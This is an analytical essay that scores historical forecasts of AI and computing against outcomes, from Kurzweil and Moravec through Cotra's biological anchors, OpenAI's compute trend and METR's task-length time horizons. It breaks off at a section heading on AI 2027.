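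Most of the error arose in the second decade. Kurzweil had also predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and Luu accepts that this was technically true for peak speed. To then meet the 2019 prediction, computing power per dollar would have had to grow 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling every ten months.

Speech recognition and translation had improved greatly by 2019, although computers were much less powerful than Kurzweil had forecast. He was right about some software abilities despite being wrong about the computing power from which he derived them.

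### Was he right but ten years early?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he predicts the right developments but gets the dates wrong. Before the 2019 results came out, people had suggested that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. Armstrong proposed checking the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was a decade too early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expected.

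Counting how many predictions have since come true is too weak a test. Most of them describe inventions that tend to stay common once they become common, so almost any optimist's score will rise with time. If Kurzweil was consistently ten years early, nearly all of the 2019 predictions should be true by 2029. By late 2026, seven of the ten extra years have passed, so about 70 percent of the misses should have become hits if the predictions were coming true at a steady rate.

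Several of Kurzweil's software predictions for 2019 have since come true. People now hold long spoken conversations with computer assistants whose personalities they can choose. Programs produce pictures, music and prose, as Kurzweil expected of his "virtual artists". Some people have formed close attachments to simulated companions, and some think that the programs they talk to are conscious. All of this was rare or crude in 2019, so the predictions were about five to ten years early.

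Most of the other predictions that missed their dates have still not come true. Chips are made of silicon rather than carbon nanotubes, and data centres still use rotating hard disks. People type on keyboards, read paper books and drive their own cars on motorways. Household robots that do more than clean floors or cut grass are rare, and so are the virtual worlds that Kurzweil expected people to enter through contact lenses and touch booths. No country has a life expectancy of 100. Some of this could change in the three years to 2029, but most of it is very unlikely to.

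Kurzweil never said how precise a calculation had to be, so the date he set for his hardware prediction could be about ten years too early or much more than that. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in 2025 for $2,000, so three of them fit within his price after inflation. At standard precision, three cards perform about 315 trillion calculations per second, six doublings short of his prediction. Nvidia's highest figure for the card counts four-bit calculations and assumes the processor can skip many of them. By that measure, three cards reach about 10,000 trillion per second, one doubling short.

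Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019. They came true in many countries in 2020 because the pandemic closed schools and offices, which had nothing to do with his law of accelerating returns. Once schools reopened, most classes met in person again. The technology had been ready for years, but people didn't want to use it that way. Slow technical progress therefore can't explain why the predictions failed, and they may still be false in 2029.

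"Right but early" therefore fairly describes many of his predictions about software, and possibly his hardware figure, but not his record as a whole.

### The missing comparison

None of these scorings compares Kurzweil with people who disagreed with him at the time, because nobody asked sceptics in 1999 to judge the same statements about 2009 and 2019 and then scored both sides. Armstrong strongly suspects that most people's predictions for 2019 would have been a lot worse than Kurzweil's, but he has no data on this. The closest thing to such data is one reader's recollection that, as a high-school student, he marked in the margins of the book whether he agreed with each prediction. He offered to look for his copy.

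Excluding undecided judgements, 27 percent of the verdicts on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were favourable. As a partial comparison, a hypothetical sceptic who gave every prediction a probability of zero would have a Brier score of about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for giving each one 50 percent. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, but if he had given each prediction 90 percent, he would have scored 0.59.

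A real sceptic who expected little change would still have agreed with Kurzweil that the world economy would not collapse, and so would have scored better than the 0.27 from rejecting everything. The same person would probably have rejected the predictions about speech and translation, on which Kurzweil did best. Testing whether his theory gave him an advantage would require looking at the statements on which the two sides disagreed, but nobody recorded which those were.

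## Dating human-level AI from computing power

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Others had tried his method before him, which is to estimate how much computation a brain performs, then extend the trend in computing power per dollar until a machine at a chosen price can do as much. If B is the brain's computing power, C is the computing power that sum buys today, and T is the doubling time, the wait is T · log₂(B/C).

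Extrapolating computing power gives a date for the hardware. To get a date for human-level AI, the forecaster must also assume that somebody will know how to program the machine by then or soon afterwards.

### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on computer vision, so he knew roughly how many instructions a program needs to find edges and movement in an image. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the comparison to estimate the power of the whole brain:

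1. The retina has a million output fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes ten million detections per second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions per second.

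In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had started from the same billion but reached only 10 trillion. His essay *The Universal Robot* puts this at ten thousand times the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled up by neuron count and later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

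The third step is the least reliable. Moravec's 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by that ratio of 1,000 would put the brain at only 1 trillion instructions per second. Scaling by volume instead raises the estimate by a factor of 100, which delays the forecast by ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina.

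Moravec thought that chess supported his figure. He calculated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and if Moravec's estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, he could have said that Kasparov used a three-hundredth.

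The last step was to extend the price curve. Moravec chose a price of $1,000 because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do one person's work. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. *Rise of the Robots* mentions a $1,600 Apple laptop that could execute 500 million instructions per second, or about 310 million per $1,000. Reaching 100 trillion instructions per second for $1,000 would take 18.3 more doublings. Counting from 1999, that would happen in 2017 if capacity doubled every 12 months, in 2026 if it doubled every 18 months and in 2036 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted the 2020s, so he didn't need the fastest rate to last.

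### When the hardware arrived

Moravec published several estimates over 24 years, and the brain's supposed power rose tenfold each time.

| Year of estimate | Brain's power (operations per second) | Hardware forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About ten years, for a few billion dollars | Supercomputers passed this level by 1998, for tens of millions |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | A $6 million machine did it in 2004 |
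| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $1,000 computer by 2030 | About 2017 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s | About 2025 |

The 1974 forecast assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but nobody funded one. Virginia Tech built the 2004 machine by wiring together 1,100 Macintosh computers. Moravec adds that several more expensive supercomputers had already passed 10 trillion operations per second.

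The accuracy of the two $1,000 forecasts depends on whether one adjusts for inflation and counts graphics processors. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, released in 2017 at $699, performs about 11 trillion calculations per second at standard precision. The RTX 5090 of 2025 performs about 105 trillion. Its $2,000 price is roughly equivalent to $1,000 in 1998, but doesn't include the rest of the computer. Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, and by that standard a $1,000 computer still falls far short of his 1998 figure. Graphics processors reach these speeds only on repetitive arithmetic, but neural networks consist mostly of this kind of arithmetic, so graphics processors seem the fairer test for AI.

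On that reading, Moravec's hardware forecasts of 1988 and 1998 were very good. He forecast up to 40 years ahead, and the machines arrived on time or early.

Moravec's forecasts of human-level AI are harder to judge than his hardware forecasts. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that machines might match humans "perhaps by the next decade", which was far too early. By 1988 he expected robots to surpass people in every important way within about 50 years. In 1998 he again allowed half a century, and *Rise of the Robots* said that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. His later forecasts therefore put human-level AI some 20 years after the hardware for it became affordable, and it is too early to score them.

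Moravec gave reasons to expect that more computing power would produce more ability. A million instructions per second had been enough to follow a white line, and 100 million were enough to follow a road. He attributed AI's slow progress from 1960 to 1990 to the machines researchers used. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful in that period, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so a typical program still ran at about a million instructions per second. Chess was an exception. Computer companies lent their best machines for it, and chess programs improved steadily. His explanation is a good answer to anyone who took those 30 years as proof that hardware didn't matter, but it doesn't show that human abilities appear when computers match the brain's computing power.

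Bostrom (1998) used the same reasoning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, which ends around 2033.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a brain-like program. A modern AI system must first be trained, which means a computer adjusts the system's internal numbers, or parameters, using a huge set of examples. Training takes far more computation than answering a single question afterwards. Moravec partly foresaw this, writing in 1998 that manufacturers might train robots on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, but he didn't account for training in his dates.

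In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when some project would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model. She defined this as a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She measured training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. To estimate how many a transformative model would need, she used six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

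| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
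| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the last 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

"Horizon" here means how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to a system has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a system that predicts the next word, but might take years for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. METR's time horizon is a different measure, the length of the tasks that a finished system can do.

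To estimate the computation done by evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. The result is 10 trillion times the lifetime anchor. Her method could handle such a wide range because its forecast depends on the logarithm of the computing requirement, as Moravec's did.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

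Combining these, she estimated about an 8 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2050. Part of this shift came from a change in what she was forecasting. She had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a scientist working remotely can do. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. That is a less demanding standard, and she thought training on short examples might be enough to meet it.

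### Which inputs were too low

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with what followed. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Neither allowed for companies running each training job for longer. Their big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 percent a year when the measured rate was about 200 percent. At their rate, the computation needed for a given result would take more than two and a half years to halve, but it was halving in under eight months.

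Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the training computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards a transformative model would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this input. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

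A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows how much this mattered. It starts with the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and finds when constant growth would reach the medium-horizon anchor. It counts better algorithms as extra computation and leaves out her ceilings and the faster growth in spending she expected before 2025.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|
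| Cotra's long-run rates, with algorithmic halving every 2.5 years | 2.5-fold | 2049 |
| Same, with algorithmic halving every 16 months | 3.1-fold | 2043 |
| Same, with the measured rate of algorithmic progress | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
| All inputs at their measured rates | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

If Cotra had used the image study's rate without adjusting it, her date would have moved by only about six years. The larger problem was that the study measured the wrong kind of task.

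The choice of anchor also mattered, more than Alexander suggests when he writes that the differences between the horizon anchors hardly matter over such a large increase in computing power. At Cotra's long-run rates, computing power reaches the long-horizon anchor about 13 years after the short-horizon one, compared with only five years at the measured rates.

Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in the measured rates. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but agreement with other forecasters doesn't confirm the date, particularly when they are looking at the same trends. The rerun shows that the original forecast was sensitive to one poorly researched number, but it doesn't show that the anchors were right.

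If GPT-3's figure grew 10.7-fold every year, it passed the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸, in about 2025. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is partial evidence against that anchor, though Cotra had given it only 5 percent of the weight. At the same rate, the figure would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029.

### Yudkowsky's objection

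Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a common name for AI with human-level abilities in all areas. He wrote the essay as a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec and Open Philanthropy, and he invented their lines.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that machines need not use computation the way brains do. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could get 20 watts of power. We can see that this comparison is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks we would find comparing their computation equally absurd if we understood how each uses it.

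He treats the date as depending on the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI would need given that knowledge. Only the first has a usable graph. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the computing power needed should keep falling, but nobody knows how fast or from what level.

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against history. He calculated that it would make algorithms about 50 times more efficient over the 15 years from 2006 to 2021. Researchers using the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times its computing power. He found this incredible, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. He took it as evidence that new methods do more than save computing power. It could equally mean that Cotra's rate was too low. If algorithms had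 become three times as efficient every year, the multiple would be about 14 million instead of 50, and the implication would be much harder to dismiss. Under either explanation, the rate he questioned turned out to be Cotra's least accurate input.

Yudkowsky also argued from the record of past forecasts. He cited Platt's law, the half-serious observation by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's date of 2050 was exactly 30 years from 2020. Yudkowsky counted Moravec among the failed forecasters, saying he had predicted human-level AI for 2010. In *Mind Children*, however, Moravec gave 2010 as the date when a supercomputer would have the necessary power, and several readers pointed out the misreading.

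Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's forecast was closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. He argued that if people could afford to build AI by brute force in 2050, somebody would probably have done it by that method or a cheaper one. New methods would make the date earlier, as Cotra had said in her report. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and answered that it assumes the brute-force method works at all.

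Karnofsky also denied that being compared to Moravec was embarrassing. He argued that if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, then Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was far better than that of the many people who thought it was nowhere in sight. He doubted that the biological anchors led automatically to a forecast of 30 years, since his own median was 40 years away and others who had studied the same analysis said 15 or less.

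### Ninety-five dated predictions

The argument over Platt's law is partly factual. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, who also ran the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. The most common dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and both resembled predictions that had already failed.

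Forecasters who understood the remaining work should have predicted shorter waits for human-level AI as that work got done. A constant wait suggests habit. People may choose a date close enough to be interesting but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. The sample may exaggerate the pattern, because people who think AI is centuries away have little reason to publish a date.

The two best-known brain-based forecasts fit the pattern poorly. Cotra's forecast of 30 years is just outside the common range, and Moravec's of 50 years is far outside it. Platt's law fits Cotra's forecast well but not Moravec's, so it is weak evidence that both came from habit.

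Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict that a technology they long for, such as one that could make them immortal, will arrive just in time for them to benefit. The predicted dates should then cluster shortly before each forecaster could expect to die, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern. Their collection of predictions therefore doesn't support critics who dismiss forecasters like Kurzweil as people trying to escape death, although the charge may still be true of individuals.

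Armstrong and Sotala had a simpler explanation for why expertise didn't help. People become good judges when they get quick and clear feedback, as chess players do, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait decades for a single answer. An AI researcher may know a lot about building programs without being any good at predicting when AI will reach human level. They therefore preferred models with explicit assumptions to unaided judgement, since other people can check the assumptions one by one.

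Critics could challenge specific assumptions in Cotra's report. Two years after she published it, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed how little evidence supported her algorithmic estimate, though his main complaint was that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law. Nobody could have corrected Hut's estimate of a hundred years for Go in this way. But being open to correction didn't make Cotra's date accurate, and readers who saw only the median may have trusted it more because so much work lay behind it.

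### Whose expectations have held up

Cotra's account of how AI would improve has done better than Yudkowsky's. She expected progress to come from training similar systems with more computation, and so far it mostly has. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 methods, would level off at about the ability one might expect of GPT-4. Current systems are far more capable than GPT-4, but they aren't a clean test of his guess because developers have changed both the design and the training, including by letting models work through a problem at length before answering. Alexander doesn't consider this the kind of break with existing methods that Yudkowsky seemed to be predicting, but it is a matter of judgement whether a change refines an old method or creates a new one.

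One of the changes was mixture of experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time. In 2021 Yudkowsky mentioned it as an example of a technique that might reduce the computing power AI needs, though he said he didn't expect it to succeed. It is now common in large models, so he was apparently wrong about this technique, although he was right that researchers would find more efficient methods.

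Yudkowsky is ahead on the date, since he thought 2050 was too late and Cotra came to agree. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. In *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to that essay, one participant argues that a forecast deserves credit only for sound reasoning and final accuracy, and that Cotra's report failed where Yudkowsky's dialogue succeeded. But we don't yet know how accurate either will prove. Yudkowsky gave no median in the dialogue, and he expected an early date partly because he thought researchers would find a new paradigm, but that isn't why progress has been faster.

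The accuracy of Moravec's forecast will also depend on which human abilities it is judged by. He ranked skills by how long computers would take to match them, with arithmetic first, then chess and proving theorems, and finally movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Today's AI systems can discuss almost any subject, but robots still struggle with housework. His date of 2050 was arguably much too late for conversation, but it may be too early to judge it until then for a robot that can do everything a person can.

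Cotra's forecast can be scored sooner. If a transformative model exists before 2030, the 8 percent probability she gave in 2020 will have a Brier score of 0.85 and the 15 percent she gave in 2022 will have a score of 0.72. If none does, the scores will be about 0.01 and 0.02. An AI that automates most AI research by 2029 but has not yet transformed the economy would meet her 2022 definition but not her 2020 one.

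## Trends in training compute and in the length of AI tasks

Cotra combined several trends, each with its own rate and limit. Other researchers have fitted a single line to a few years of AI data and extended it. A 2018 line tracked the computation used to train the largest AI systems, which fell behind the line almost at once. A 2025 line tracks METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can do. Time horizons have since risen faster than that line.

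### OpenAI's compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the compute used to train prominent AI systems since 2012, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

When a research paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips probably reached, usually a third. For AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go only by playing against itself, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017. This 300,000-fold increase means compute doubled every 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*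 quotes an earlier version of the analysis, in which OpenAI pointed out that doubling every 18 months would have produced only 12-fold growth.

Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. Amodei and Hernandez thought this could go on for several more years, because the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million while the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They acknowledged that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would stop soon. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman went further in 2018, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the growth to continue for five years with existing hardware technology.

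### The cost of continuing

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. Computation was growing tenfold about every year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. A technology company that spent its whole research budget of $20 billion on one run could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government that spent 1 percent of GDP could manage five to six. Specialised chips that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. (A slip in converting the rates made his dates three to six months too late, which hardly matters here.)

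He presented these as upper limits, since the growth could stop earlier if AI proved less useful than investors hoped. Even as upper limits, they cast doubt on Brockman's forecast of five years.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for a research centre at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise with Google's rental prices for its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. If the trend continued, by May 2023 the largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson. By October 2024 it would cost more than the yearly budget of the Apollo programme, and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already.

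If the price of computation halved every two years, the cost of a single training run would still pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later than without the price decline. Lohn and Musser estimated that by December 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the number of chips by a factor of ten, that date would be only one year later. Growth was so steep that errors in the critics' inputs had little effect on their dates, as was also true of Moravec's.

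### How far the line missed

The trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, just under twice as many as AlphaGo Zero. A 2021 forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, noted that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once in three years, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

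Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the largest amount Epoch AI has been able to estimate. The table compares this figure with what four simple forecasts would have given for that month.

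| Forecast for July 2025 | FLOP | Error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's growth rate, starting from AlphaGo Zero | 3 × 10³¹ | 4.7 too high |
| The trend line as Lohn and Musser drew it | 5 × 10²⁹ | 3.0 too high |
| Doubling every two years, starting from AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 too low |
| No change from AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10²³ | 3.5 too low |

Extrapolating from the last point on OpenAI's chart, AlphaGo Zero, gives a figure about 50,000 times too high, which is a larger error than assuming no growth at all. Much of the error comes from starting with an exceptional system. Lohn and Musser's line passes through 20,000 petaflop/s-days at the release of GPT-3 but only about 35 in October 2017, so AlphaGo Zero was some 50 times above the line, and extrapolating from it carries that excess into later estimates.

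Amodei and Hernandez spoke only of several more years, so it would be unfair to judge their forecast against 2025. But the forecast also fails over shorter periods. Brockman's five years ended in mid-2023, when the trend extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 300 times the training compute of Grok 4.

The third row uses the growth rate from 1959 to 2012, which OpenAI added to its analysis later. A forecast by critics that growth would return to that rate would have come closest, but it would still have been too low by a factor of about 200. Neither Carey nor Lohn and Musser predicted this. They said when growth had to slow but not what rate would follow, so their forecasts can be scored only on the slowdown, which they predicted correctly.

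Lohn and Musser were less successful at predicting what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and narrower applications, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread the training of systems like GPT-3 over many more chips. The compute used in the largest known training run has since grown about 1,600-fold. Developers used more chips and trained for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be a poor use of money. Developers could reach that limit around 2027, and Epoch AI warns that growth may slow afterward.

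The cost argument also applies to the slower trend, but at a later date. Epoch AI finds that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 22 months.

### What the extra computation was supposed to buy

Carey also asked which milestones the trend would pass before it ended. The median estimate he used for simulating a human brain was 10¹⁸ operations a second. Running the simulation for 18 years, so that it could learn as much as a person does by adulthood, would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend would have passed this total within three and a half years, by early 2022. Grok 4's training compute came close to it in 2025.

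Carey said that this much computation would be roughly enough for adult human intelligence if the learning algorithm were as efficient as the brain's. Grok 4 could not learn everything an 18-year-old can, so either its algorithm was less efficient or the estimate was too low. Reaching the amount of computation in Cotra's lifetime anchor was likewise not enough by itself to produce the ability.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, published by AI Impacts in 2018, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the trend was good news for AI. If the progress of those six years had required 300,000 times as much computation, further progress might require similar increases. He compared AI with drug development, where spending has grown exponentially but the flow of new drugs has not. His argument suggested that a slowdown in computation growth would be a serious problem for AI. But AI systems kept improving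 quickly even as the computation used fell thousands of times short of the extrapolated trend, partly because algorithms became more efficient much faster than Cotra and others had assumed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tried to measure AI ability itself rather than computation, which is an input to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from software engineering and related research. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a certain type of program. Longer ones include fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script to convert data between formats (56 minutes) and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).

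METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had completed while being timed. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a pass or a failure.

To turn these results into a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each system:

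p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.86. The curve gives it an 80 percent chance of completing a 12-minute task, 50 percent for a one-hour task, 23 percent for a four-hour task and 14 percent for an eight-hour task. The system can therefore sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the system spends working, which the method ignores.

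In the last step, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. They are more confident in this rate than in any single system's horizon, because a sample of unusually easy tasks would raise the whole line without making it steeper.

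"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" extrapolated the trend in task length and projected that AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person one month of work (167 hours) by mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. According to the paper, the interval left out the two largest uncertainties, which were future changes in the trend and whether it holds for real work.

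### The forecast after one year

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised set of tasks. The table extends this horizon at one doubling every 207 days and compares the result with METR's later estimates.

| System | Released | Projected horizon | METR's estimate | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.7 |
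| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 3.8 |

The projection was about four times too low after a year, though a no-change forecast of one hour would have been 12 times too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee in early 2026, reported that forecasts made only a month before already felt much too conservative. The trend since 2019 had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026.

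The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain than the others. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a handful of public tasks about optimising programs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the result shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. With the lower figure, the projection is too low by a factor of 2.3, about the same as for the previous two systems.

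The size of the error also depends on the starting point. The projection was already off by a factor of 1.7 after two months, when o3 came out. A projection that starts from o3 gives 4.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with the measured 5.3, and 5.4 hours for Opus 4.6. By that calculation, a doubling time of seven months held up fairly well until the end of 2025. The trend seems to have steepened, but by less than the factor of four suggests.

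### Noise, a correction and a ceiling

METR's 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from under 3 hours to just over 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR also found a mistake in its own calculation. Its software penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest systems, a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task, so the penalty inflated their horizons. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the earlier figures in the table do not.

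One of METR's checks shows that the method can behave strangely for a system near the end of the task set. The analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although a better record on easy tasks should raise it. With no failures on short tasks to account for, the software fitted a steeper curve, which dropped to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

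The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length. It has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which again inflates the highest horizons. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30 percent, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60 percent.

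All these problems get worse as systems approach the longest tasks in the set. METR treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which fits its own trend lines to METR's data, leaves out systems above that limit. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon every seven months gives a little over four hours for that month. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* still gave Mythos as the last point on the chart.

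### The steeper forecast of *AI 2027*

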